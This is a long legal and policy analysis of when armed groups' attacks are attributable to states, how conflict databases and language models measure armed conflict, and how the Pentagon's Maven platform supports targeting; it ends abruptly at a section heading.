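The ICJ's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) is still the leading judgment on when a state's support for an armed group amounts to an armed attack. The judges accepted that a state can commit an armed attack by sending an armed group to carry out violence as grave as an attack by regular troops. They took this rule from the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which also covers a state's "substantial involvement" in such an operation.

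In the majority's view, giving rebels weapons or logistical support could be an unlawful use of force or unlawful interference, but it was not an armed attack. The victim state therefore had no right to use force against the supplier in self-defence, even if the rebels caused serious harm. Judge Robert Jennings objected that weapons could be an important part of an armed attack when a state combined them with other kinds of involvement.

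The American claim failed on other grounds too. A state may defend another only if the victim declares that it is under attack and asks for help, and El Salvador had not done so when the American operations began. The operations also failed the test of necessity, because they began months after the Salvadoran government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981.

The judges used a different test to decide whether the United States was legally responsible for the contras' own crimes. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. Money, training, weapons and even help in choosing targets were not enough to prove this. The judges did hold the United States responsible for the mining of the ports, because the people who carried it out were in American pay and acting on American instructions.

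The same judgment shows that the existence of an armed conflict is a separate question from the right to use force. The judges classified the fighting between the contras and Nicaragua's government as a non-international armed conflict, but the United States was still not entitled to use force in Nicaragua. Even if software had correctly detected that conflict, the detection would not have justified approving the mining.

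### When a group's acts become a state's acts

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Three of them matter most for armed groups:

- Article 4 covers state organs. Whatever an army or intelligence service does in its official role is an act of the state, even if it disobeys orders.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct in question.
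- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The usual example of Article 11 is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants first acted on their own, but Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to continue it. The Court held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone would not make an attack an act of the state, so a program that searched official speeches for approval could easily attribute too many attacks to states.

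Article 8 leaves open how much control a state must have. In Duško Tadić's 1999 appeal, the judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the Nicaragua test was too strict for organized groups. They required only "overall control", which a state has if it finances or equips a group and also helps coordinate or plan its general military activity. The state does not have to order each operation, because the group has its own chain of command. For individuals and disorganized groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later approval.

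They adopted this test to find out whether the war in Bosnia was international. The Bosnian Serb army was formally separate from the army in Belgrade, but Belgrade paid many of its officers and shared its military aims. In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered the same army in a case about the Srebrenica genocide. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but rejected it for state responsibility and kept effective control, reasoning that a state should answer only for its own conduct.

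The same facts can therefore lead to opposite answers about whether a state controls an armed group. If a foreign state pays a rebel army and helps plan its campaign, the conflict may be international even though the state is not responsible for a particular massacre. A database entry reading "state-controlled: yes" would need to specify which test it used and for what purpose. The same problem arises in recent American claims about links between Venezuela's government and drug cartels.

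### The Wall opinion and Congo

Neither Nicaragua nor the Commission's articles settled whether a state may defend itself against an armed group when no state is responsible for the group's attack. The Court came closest to rejecting that right in its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel had cited self-defence, but the Court described Article 51 as applying to an armed attack "by one State against another State" and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state.

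The Court's second reason was that Israel controlled the territory from which the threat came, so the situation differed from the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the Security Council had recognized the right of self-defence in general terms. Because the Court gave both reasons, it is hard to know how far the first applies elsewhere. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits self-defence to attacks by states.

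The question came before the ICJ again a year later, in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda had sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where a Ugandan rebel group called the Allied Democratic Forces had bases. Uganda argued that the DRC had consented to the troops' presence until 11 September 1998, that Uganda had acted in self-defence from then until July 1999, and that the DRC had consented again after that under a ceasefire agreement.

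As the American Society of International Law (ASIL) points out, Uganda never said that the DRC's own army had attacked it. The judges found no satisfactory evidence that the DRC's government was involved in the rebels' attacks, and they rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence. They did not need to decide whether Uganda's response was necessary and proportionate, but added that capturing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border would not seem either necessary or proportionate.

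The Court also declined to decide whether a state may ever defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. It ruled only that Uganda had no right of self-defence *against the DRC*. Judges Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma thought the Court should have decided the broader question. They argued that a state does not lose its right of self-defence merely because its attacker operates from an area where the government has almost no authority.

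Congo is therefore a poor training example of a simple "no" for a classifier. Uganda lost because the evidence did not show that the DRC was responsible for the rebels' attacks, and Uganda's capture of distant towns would have been hard to justify even under a broad right to fight the rebels. The Court still applied the laws of war to Uganda's troops, even though Uganda had no right to be there, and found that the troops had violated those laws.

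### The 2014 letters on Syria

In June 2014 Islamic State, an armed group that controlled parts of Syria, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul. Iraq asked for military help. In a letter to the Security Council that September, it said that the group had a safe haven outside Iraq's borders and that the United States was leading efforts to strike it. Iraq could consent to strikes on its own territory, but not on Syria's.

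On 23 September 2014, as it began bombing in Syria, the United States wrote to the UN that it was defending Iraq and itself, and that Syria's government was "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory. Supporters of this doctrine do not require the victim state to attribute the attack to the host state. Australia, Canada and Turkey made similar arguments in 2015. In its letter of November 2014, Britain relied on the defence of Iraq and did not use the phrase "unwilling or unable". Germany later argued more narrowly that Syria did not effectively control the area Islamic State occupied. Syria objected to foreign strikes without its consent.

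Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds earlier versions of the argument, made by South Africa after it attacked Namibian fighters in Zambia in 1980 and by Turkey after it crossed into Iraq in 1996. The doctrine has roots in the law of neutrality, which requires a neutral country to stop warring states from using its territory against each other.

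The doctrine's supporters start from the text of Article 51, which does not say that the attacker must be a state. Webster's formula also came from a dispute about an armed group, after British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. Supporters also argue that a government that cannot control its border may be unable to stop a group from killing its neighbour's civilians, and that the neighbour can't wait until that government recovers.

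Opponents reply that Article 51 is an exception to a ban on force between states, so its failure to specify who the attacker must be is weak evidence for a broad right. Foreign missiles would land on the soil of a host state that may have done nothing wrong. In practice the attacking state decides whether the host is unwilling or unable, which favours powerful countries. Opponents also dispute the evidence from state practice, because many governments neither endorsed the American position nor objected to it. Their silence may reflect either agreement or a wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

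The factors for judging a host's ability are also vague. The lists Terranova cites include:

- whether the host has taken reasonable care to stop armed groups from using its territory
- how often the groups have attacked across the border
- whether the host investigates and prosecutes the attackers
- whether it has enough resources to deal with them
- its reputation for complying with international law.

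A program could collect evidence on most of these, but a reputation score would be dangerous because it could count old disputes against a government that is now cooperating fully.

Terranova would drop "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Armed groups may acquire AI-enabled weapons that poor countries cannot stop, and those countries would then be exposed to foreign attacks through no fault of their own. Dropping it would protect weak but cooperative governments. However, a victim state could have no military remedy when such a government tries to stop a group, fails, and still refuses to let foreign forces in.

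### One raid, four answers

Suppose gunmen from group X cross from State B into State A and kill 60 people. State B's intelligence service has financed and armed the group for years and helps plan its general campaign, but there is no evidence that it sent the gunmen or directed this raid. The group's camps are in a valley that State B's army left two years ago. State B refuses to act against the camps or let State A's forces in. Another raid is imminent, and only force would stop it.

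| Legal view | Decisive fact | May State A use force in State B? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack must be attributable, and this requires effective control | No evidence that State B directed the raid | No |
| The attack must be attributable, and overall control is enough | State B funds the group and helps plan its campaign | Yes, against the group and possibly State B |
| Force is lawful if the host is unwilling or unable | State B refuses to act or cooperate | Yes, against the group |
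| Force is lawful where the host has lost control of the territory | State B does not govern the valley | Yes, against the group in the valley |

Any use of force would still have to be proportionate. A lawyer might also try to change the first answer by arguing that State B was "substantially involved" in the raid. But the facts are the same in every row, so better surveillance of the valley would not show which row states the law correctly.

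The term "effective control" also has two meanings here. In the first row it means a state's control over an armed operation, but Germany used it in 2015 to mean a government's control over territory. State B has neither kind of control in this case. Its lack of control over the operation counts against State A's claim, while its lack of control over the territory supports that claim. A programmer who used one variable for both meanings would get at least one row wrong.

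If the gunmen had damaged an empty border post and killed no one, the gravity requirement would matter too. On the American view this could still be an armed attack, while the Court might regard it as a frontier incident. The programmer would also have to choose between these views.

A program could display all four answers, but State A would still have to decide which one to act on. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expected governments to make this choice when they built their systems. A state that interprets the Charter permissively would train its software on different historical examples than a state reluctant to use force would. Legal positions also change with governments, so the state would have to keep revising the code.

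### What prediction can contribute

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) introduced the article by Deeks and colleagues as probably the first to examine AI's role in decisions to resort to force. Most earlier writing was about weapons used in wars that had already begun. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could enter these decisions: a system might respond to an attack automatically, or it might advise the people who decide. It reports that contractors working with American special forces had already tested software for predicting Taliban attacks.

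Such a forecast is useful evidence of what an armed group will do next. But the United States was already fighting the Taliban, so it did not need the software's forecast to establish a right to use force in Afghanistan.

Deeks and colleagues thought that software could detect a cyber-attack in progress fairly easily, because such attacks leave measurable patterns in network traffic. Predicting an invasion is much harder. A government may move troops to a border as a bluff, as Iraq did near Kuwait in the 1990s. Software would also have few examples to learn from, because states have recognized only a small number of armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances varied greatly.

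Roscini thinks prediction could help more in judging necessity and proportionality. Software could estimate whether sanctions would work, which strikes would stop an attack soonest, and how much damage a response would cause. It might also estimate the chance that a state will attack again, much as some American courts use software to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The comparison is weak because there are very few armed attacks to compare, whereas courts have thousands of defendants.

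Roscini nevertheless doubts that anyone can turn necessity and proportionality into code, because both depend on what is reasonable or excessive in the circumstances. The argument relies partly on a 2019 ICRC paper, which reported that AI could recognize objects but not reason about abstract concepts. That evidence is out of date, because language models can now apply an open-ended standard to a set of facts and give reasons. But it is still difficult to weigh a country's safety against the harm of a war, and there is still disagreement about what the standards mean.

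Roscini also observes that the quantitative reading of proportionality would be easier to program, since it compares the size of two attacks. This gives engineers a reason to prefer it, although most scholars reject it. Software built on this reading might approve a large retaliation after a large attack, even if a much smaller response would end the danger.

Better prediction could also tempt governments to act earlier. Some commentators have suggested relaxing the imminence requirement when, for example, a system forecasts that an erratic leader will eventually invade a neighbour. Roscini replies that a forecast is only a probability, and that an attack in the distant future leaves more time for peaceful alternatives. An early warning can therefore weaken the case for immediate force.

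Katie Johnston argues in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (International Law Studies, 2026) that AI leaves the armed-attack threshold unchanged. The threshold depends on scale and effects, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine started the violence, or whether either was mistaken. Johnston leaves many of the remaining questions to the general rules on attribution.

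### What carries over to attribution

Roscini expressly sets aside the question of whether the attacker must be a state, and most of this work contains little about the control tests. Johnston's argument extends easily to those tests. If group X used an AI-guided drone in the raid, State A would still have to ask whether State B had sent the group or controlled the operation.

The argument about vague standards applies less well to effective control, which mostly depends on who gave the orders for a particular past operation. Software that searched intercepted messages and payment records could help to establish this. Forecasting the group's next attack would not help, because a group can be highly predictable without taking orders from anyone.

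Prediction is more relevant to the unwilling or unable doctrine, which partly concerns whether the host state will stop the next attack. But a model trained on police budgets and past failures would probably rate the same poor countries as unable every year. State A would still have to examine what the host was doing about this particular group.

Attribution is also vulnerable to deception. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over computers in a third country and uses them to provoke the victim into striking that country. The attacker could add fake messages and videos, which might feed into the victim's software. Even without AI, attribution can be slow. After a South Korean warship sank in 2010, weeks passed before the government in Seoul blamed North Korea.

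Deeks and colleagues also imagine a program running on servers in State A that causes deadly explosions in State B. Nobody knows who wrote the program, and State A refuses to switch the servers off. They leave open whether State B may destroy the servers with a missile. States that accept self-defence against armed groups have at least expected the victim state to identify the group, so allowing the strike would take the right of self-defence further than the claims about Syria did.

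### When the software is wrong

A state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Its armed forces are state organs under Article 4, and Deeks and colleagues argue that a state must answer for the algorithms its forces deploy just as it answers for its soldiers. Pacholska, a legal scholar, likewise finds that military AI raises no unique problems for state responsibility.

It is less clear whether every mistaken use of force is unlawful. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, considers a drone that a state sends abroad to kill a member of a terrorist group. Its facial recognition fails and it kills a civilian instead, perhaps in a third country that the state never meant to enter. Buchan asks whether the ban on force requires an intention to cause the harm, and how closely the state's conduct must be connected to that harm.

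Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which could mean that a state breaks the law whenever it responds with force to an attack that never happened. But in 1988, after an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for an honest mistake. Several other governments seemed to agree.

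In later work on AI, Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and make an objectively reasonable judgment. In one example, an underwater drone misreads the lawful passage of two foreign warships as an imminent attack and sinks them. Whether the state broke the law would depend partly on how well it had trained and tested the drone. Deeks would also expect the state to require very high confidence levels, have friendly hackers attack the system, and test it against other autonomous systems. If states thought these measures went beyond what reasonableness ordinarily requires, Deeks would encourage them to adopt a stricter standard.

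The same approach could cover some errors about attribution. If an enemy forged the messages linking State B to the raid, State A might argue that its mistake was reasonable, provided it had checked for forgery. Its position would be weaker if the messages were genuine but its programmers had used the overall control test where the law required effective control, because the case for excusing honest mistakes concerns mistakes of fact and this would be a mistake of law.

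## Conflict databases: the closest existing attempt to measure the threshold

A program that computed the threshold for armed conflict would need data about violence, which several research projects already collect. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden counts deaths to decide whether a conflict exists. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) records individual events and leaves that decision to its users. At RULAC, the Geneva project, lawyers apply the organization and intensity tests. These projects provide a good deal of information about how much violence there is, but they have much more difficulty establishing which group committed it and how well organized that group was.

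### Uppsala's 25 deaths

UCDP records a "state-based armed conflict" when a government and an armed group fight over a stated disagreement and at least 25 people die in the fighting in a calendar year. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) specifies that the group must have announced a name and that the disagreement must concern who governs the country, its political system or the status of a territory. It counts sticks and stones as arms. UCDP classifies the conflict as a "war" if at least 1,000 people die in the fighting in a year.

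UCDP counts deaths separately for each pair of opponents, so if two groups fight the same government over the same issue and 20 people die in each fight, it records no conflict. It also counts by calendar year, so 30 deaths between June and September are enough, but 30 between November and February may fall short in both years. A single attack can also be enough, as the 1998 Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland was. Under the legal tests, one isolated bombing would be a weak basis for finding an armed conflict.

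Such a rule makes classification consistent. Researchers who agree on the number of deaths will usually agree on whether there was an armed conflict, and they can compare 1950 with 2025. But the result can differ from a court's finding. In Kosovo, the death count had probably passed 25 by early March 1998, weeks before the armed conflict began according to the ICTY judges in Haradinaj.

UCDP's test of organization is also much weaker than the legal one. A group qualifies if it has a name and is using force in a planned political campaign, even if its leaders cannot discipline their members.

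People apply these rules, using software to help them search and check. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes the coders as full-time, long-term employees, many of whom become specialists in a region. Each month they search news reports for words such as "kill" and "massacre", then turn to local media, human rights reports and other specialized sources. They search harder when a few more deaths would bring a conflict over the threshold. For every event they enter a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. More than 50 automatic tests check for mistakes, but only a human coder may change an entry.

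UCDP also keeps a list of unclear cases. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these as conflicts that probably meet the definition, but where information is missing on one criterion, such as how organized the group is. A program applying the legal tests would need a similar third answer besides yes and no.

### ACLED's events

ACLED sets no minimum number of deaths. It sorts events into six types: battles, protests, riots, explosions and other remote violence, violence against civilians, and "strategic developments" such as peace agreements. A battle is a violent clash between two organized armed groups. The coders assume, without testing, that such groups act cohesively. ACLED deliberately does not combine events into wars or conflicts.

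Using the number of events to measure intensity requires understanding how ACLED counts them. ACLED records five days of fighting in one place as five events. It counts an airstrike during a ground battle as part of the battle.

Death counts are even less reliable. ACLED calls them "the most biased and least accurate component of conflict reporting", partly because armed groups exaggerate or hide them. When sources disagree, coders enter the lowest figure. They record "dozens" as 12 and "hundreds" as 100, and if a report mentions only "casualties", which could mean injuries, they enter zero. Two clashes that each killed "dozens" would therefore add up to 24 deaths, so a programmer who applied Uppsala's threshold of 25 to ACLED's figures would find no conflict, even though the real number could be far higher.

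Group names cause a different problem. ACLED generally records splinter groups separately, but it sometimes uses an umbrella name, such as "Opposition Rebels" in Syria. When the attackers are unknown, it records them as an "Unidentified Armed Group". These events stay in the data, but a program could not tell which group to assign them to.

About 200 researchers code the events, each familiar with the relevant region and language. A regional manager and then a global team check the entries for consistency (ACLED 2023). *LEMONADE* (2025), a paper on a multilingual dataset of such events, reports an internal check of 1,265 events against ACLED's codebook. Five had the wrong event type, 32 had missing entities, and fewer than 1 percent of all individual labels contained an error. These good results show that the researchers followed the codebook, but not that the original news reports were true.

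ACLED is also starting to automate. In *Assessing Challenges*, Hart (2026), ACLED's head of global data collection, describes selective use of AI and automated tagging as a response to rising costs, tighter funding and pressure to publish quickly.

### RULAC's lawyers

RULAC's classifications are the closest to what a targeting program would need, because they are legal judgments about whether an armed conflict exists. RULAC lists more than 110 armed conflicts, involving at least 55 states and more than 70 armed groups. Its legal experts know of no other institution that publishes such classifications systematically. They work from public sources, such as newspapers and reports by international organizations, and have no staff in the field. They warn that their updates may lag behind fast-moving events.

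When several parties are fighting, lawyers divide the situation into pairs and classify each relationship as international or non-international. UCDP also has a category, "internationalized intrastate", for a civil war that foreign troops have joined. RULAC's *Contemporary challenges for classification* explains that descriptive categories of this kind have no legal significance. If a foreign state attacks a group without the host state's consent, RULAC follows the ICRC and recognizes a parallel conflict between the two states. Some scholars see only a non-international conflict there, and others think the whole conflict becomes international. A program trained on RULAC's entries would learn RULAC's position on this question.

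### What software can already code

*Harnessing the power of Artificial Intelligence to uncover patterns of violence* (Terry and Dany, 2023) describes a year-long project in which the ICRC and Swiss data scientists tried to re-sort ACLED's events into categories based on humanitarian and human rights law. The ICRC wanted to see when armed forces and groups became more or less violent, so that it could look for the reasons and raise them in its confidential talks with commanders.

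ACLED gives each event only one type. If attackers kill four villagers, abduct ten and burn twenty houses, the database may record only an "attack". The new tool could add categories for killing, abduction and destruction of property. Legal experts listed the categories they wanted in a codebook, and two existing language models assigned them to events based on each event's written description. Other components identified the attacker and the target and were designed to separate civilian from military casualties.

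The team tested the tool on several thousand events from Colombia, Ethiopia and Ukraine. The result was a working prototype whose categories experts could change with little new training data. Terry and Dany give no accuracy figure, and they wanted to fix problems with identifying and naming the attackers before analysts used the tool. The categories also describe conduct, so a program could label every abduction correctly without indicating whether an armed conflict existed.

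Language models have since become much better at this kind of work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same 100 reports of political violence in Pakistan and the same 12-category codebook. They measured agreement with the dataset's original labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and GPT-5.5 0.64, while the students averaged 0.46. The students had no training in the task and could not discuss difficult reports, so an experienced team might have done better.

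Cheaper models with less guidance make more mistakes. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, sort 37,709 terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. Given only the category names, the model was right about 71 percent of the time. Some of its errors may have been reasonable, because an incident can have up to three types and only the first counted as correct.

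Models reproduce a conflict database's event types best when researchers train them on its past entries. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) trained two models on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The two models reproduced ACLED's event types for Nigeria and Cameroon with 94 to 97 percent accuracy, compared with 62 to 79 percent for four small general-purpose models.

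Even an accurate model may not be following the rules it has been given. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases greatly improved how four small models coded political events. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21 percent of the answers, although every definition stayed the same. The courts' indicators have no official order, so anyone who put them into a prompt would have to check whether the order affected the result.

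Errors that favour one side are more harmful than random ones because they do not cancel out over thousands of events. In Muki and Owolabi's tests on Nigeria, the small model Mistral 7B recognized attacks on civilians about 22 percentage points less often when state forces were involved. AfroConfliBERT, one of the specially trained models, showed no significant gap in Nigeria, but in Cameroon it was more likely to mislabel an event as an attack on civilians if state forces were involved.

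None of these studies used a model to decide whether a situation was an armed conflict. They show that software can supply many of the facts for the legal tests, but someone still has to decide how to combine those facts.

### Scoring two invented groups

Suppose a programmer scores two groups from 0 to 10 on five indicators of organization and five of intensity. All the numbers are invented. The Ridge Front is a large, well-supplied rural group whose leaders rarely punish fighters who disobey. The Harbour Network is a smaller, disciplined urban group that attacks often but kills few people. To count as an armed conflict, a situation must average at least 5 on organization and at least 5 on intensity.

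The programmer considers two ways of weighting the indicators. Equal weights are defensible because judges do not rank the indicators. The "selective" weighting follows the ICTY judges, who in Boškoski stressed leaders' control over their fighters and in Haradinaj stressed daily clashes and the army's involvement. Discipline gets 40 percent of the organization score and command gets 30 percent. Clashes get 40 percent of the intensity score and the state's military response gets 30 percent. Every other indicator gets 10 percent.

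| Invented scores | Ridge Front | Harbour Network |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 7 | 7 |
| Operations | 7 | 5 |
| Logistics | 7 | 4 |
| Discipline | 2 | 7 |
| Speaking with one voice | 5 | 4 |
| **Organization, equal weights** | **5.6** | **5.4** |
| **Organization, selective weights** | **4.8** | **6.2** |
| Frequency and spread of clashes | 7 | 7 |
| Weapons | 6 | 3 |
| Casualties | 5 | 3 |
| Displacement of civilians | 6 | 2 |
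| State's military response | 7 | 7 |
| **Intensity, equal weights** | **6.2** | **4.4** |
| **Intensity, selective weights** | **6.6** | **5.7** |
| **Armed conflict, equal weights?** | **Yes** | **No** |
| **Armed conflict, selective weights?** | **No** | **Yes** |

The two weightings give opposite results for both groups on the same facts. With equal weights, the state may attack the Ridge Front's fighters because of their status, but it must treat the Harbour Network's members under law-enforcement rules. With selective weights, the reverse is true. No court has said which weights are correct, and the cut-off of 5 is just as arbitrary.

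Missing evidence makes this worse. Discipline is difficult to observe from outside, and much of what a government knows about it may come from secret intelligence, so outsiders could not check a score based on it. If nobody knows how disciplined the Ridge Front is, its discipline score could be anything from 0 to 10. The group passes the organization test at any of those scores if the weights are equal, but with selective weights its organization score could be anywhere from 4.0 to 8.0, and the programmer's guess about discipline decides the result.

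Errors in the event data can also change the verdict. Suppose the score for clashes is the number of clashes in six months divided by ten, so the Harbour Network's 7 stands for 70 clashes. If other groups were responsible for 20 of them, the score falls to 5. With selective weights, the network's intensity score then drops from 5.7 to 4.9, which is too low to count as an armed conflict.

Nakamura and colleagues propose handling such doubts by calculating the result twice, once counting every ambiguous text as a no and once as a yes. If the authorship of those 20 clashes were uncertain, the program would report an intensity between 4.9 and 5.7 and could not give a verdict. This range would be less convenient for an operator than a single number, but more accurate.

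### Too few legal labels

Programmers usually set weights by fitting them to examples with known answers. Here the answers would have to come from lawyers, and few such answers exist. Courts have very rarely found that a situation was not an armed conflict, and RULAC's list, though longer than the set of court judgments, also consists of situations that its experts consider armed conflicts. RULAC monitors other violence that might qualify, and calls this "the invisible part of our work". With so few negative examples, a program that always answered "armed conflict" would be right nearly every time.

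RULAC also usually puts several groups fighting the same government in a single entry, rather than creating a separate entry for each pair of opponents. A program learning how organized one group must be to meet the threshold would therefore have fewer than 110 useful examples.

A language model could avoid the fitting problem, since a programmer could give it the judgments and the facts and ask for a reasoned classification. But the programmer would still need known answers to test it, and experts may disagree about borderline cases. In a small test on political texts, Nakamura and colleagues found that specialists agreed 93 percent of the time on texts that were easy for the models, but only 60 percent on texts the models disagreed on.

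Clearer instructions can reduce this disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook on another subject, agreement among their human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Researchers can define their own concepts this way, but a programmer who did the same with the organization test would be choosing between readings that courts have left open. Better agreement would not show that the choice was legally correct.

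### What a crude score can still show

A rough measure is more useful at the extremes. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so if a group scores no more than 2 on every indicator of intensity, no choice of weights can bring the average up to 5. If a government claimed to be at war with a group that had taken part in three clashes in a year, with no known deaths and no one displaced, lawyers could see that the claim was probably unfounded without agreeing on weights.

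The main danger is that the data may miss violence that occurred. Journalists may be unable to reach the area, and ACLED records zero deaths when a report doesn't mention any. A low score is therefore a reason to look for more evidence before rejecting the claim that a conflict exists. A high score is limited evidence of a conflict, because the total may include other groups' violence and the group must also pass the organization test.

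Event data could also show that fighting had died down. ACLED publishes new data every week, so a program could alert lawyers when clashes with a group had almost stopped. UCDP's yearly dataset is less suitable. It does not mark any conflict that was active in the latest year as ended, because UCDP cannot know whether the conflict will continue into the next. A long lull would be a good reason to review an old decision, though it would not prove that the conflict had legally ended.

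### Mexico's cartels

Mexico's drug cartel violence shows how far a database rule and a legal classification can diverge. In February 2019, RULAC concluded that Mexico and the Jalisco Cartel New Generation were parties to a non-international armed conflict. Geneva Academy's *International Humanitarian Law Applies to the Armed Confrontations* (2019) bases this conclusion on the level of violence and the cartel's organization. Geneva Academy's *Two New Non-International Armed Conflicts in Mexico Involving the Sinaloa Drug Cartel* (2020) reports that RULAC added two more conflicts in March 2020, one between Mexico and the Sinaloa Cartel and another between the two cartels.

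Under UCDP's definition, a cartel that fights soldiers to protect its smuggling routes is not in a state-based conflict, however many people die, because it has no stated aim concerning government or territory. The ICRC, by contrast, considers motives irrelevant. UCDP puts fighting between cartels in a separate category, "non-state conflict", which requires two organized groups and at least 25 deaths in a year, but no dispute over government or territory.

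RULAC withdrew all three classifications in December 2022. Geneva Academy's *Mexico* (2022) points to the difficulty of attributing acts of violence to specific cartels. For almost four years, RULAC had recognized a conflict between Mexico and the Jalisco cartel that did not fit UCDP's definition of a state-based conflict. UCDP still counts fighting between cartels as non-state conflict, including fighting that RULAC no longer lists. Uppsala University used Mexico's cartels as its example of non-state conflicts in its figures for 2025, when such conflicts killed around 14,500 people worldwide.

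A crude score would not have settled whether the violence in Mexico amounted to armed conflict. Mexico had far too much violence to dismiss the claim as baseless, but a program that counted all of it together would not have addressed the problem of attribution. A program that required a named cartel for each clash would have run into the same problem as in the Harbour Network example, where 20 doubtful clashes were enough to change the result.

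Copying the lawyers' answer would not have been safe either. RULAC's country page, *Mexico*, last updated in April 2020, still describes the government as a party to armed conflicts with both cartels, a classification that RULAC has withdrawn.

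## Maven and the campaign in Somalia

Armed forces know much more about their enemies than the researchers who build conflict databases do. The US military follows armed groups with drones and satellites, intercepts their calls, and knows which strikes it carried out. It now combines much of this information in one platform, the Maven Smart System. If any existing software could compute the threshold for an armed conflict, Maven would be a good candidate. Somalia was one of the first places where the military used Maven's AI, during a long campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab.

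### From video to strike

The Pentagon set up Project Maven because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data analytics company, became the main partner. "Maven" covers both the AI models that detect objects and the Maven Smart System, the platform where people work with the detections. Two useful accounts of the platform are CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by a Washington think tank, and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the army corps that developed it. Together they describe roughly seven steps:

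1. Data feeds. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has since added more.
2. Detection. Computer-vision models find possible targets in the images and draw a yellow box around them.
3. Validation. A person reviews the model's label.
4. Target management. Staff choose and prioritize targets, and send requests to strike them up the chain of command.
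5. Strike options. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The order. The user picks an option and orders the strike in the same program.
7. Damage assessment. Staff watch the result through the same sensors and store their assessment.

During the 2026 war with Iran, the platform also suggested munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

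The main benefit is speed. In exercises, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both chosen and dismissed targets. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have about 72 seconds per decision. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes one officer's account, "Accept. Accept. Accept.", of approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

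In the exercises, soldiers also filtered the objects they had found "down to the lawful valid targets". This legal step separates lawful targets from unlawful ones within a war. It is not designed to determine whether a war exists, and the scenario of an exercise can assume one.

### What language models add

Language models let analysts query the platform in ordinary language, and can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An official quoted in Manson's book credited the models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Anthropic's Claude was providing these functions when the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms in early 2026.

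CSIS also describes a tool that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. It tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and includes a "policy library" that runs on a language model. Maven already has software that matches government policy to particular requests. The Pentagon could presumably build a similar library of legal opinions about armed conflicts, but the public descriptions of Maven do not mention one.

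### How widely the military uses it

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by September 2026. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) had licences by early 2026. The Marine Corps expanded its access in October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

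On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 budget.

Maven's largest known use so far began in late February 2026, when it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours. The organization and intensity tests did not apply to the Iran war, because it was fought between states, but the war raised the question of how targets get onto a list. On 28 February a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran says at least 168 people died. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes a Washington Post report that the school was on an American target list. If so, the list already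 contained the mistake before the strike.

### What a target record contains

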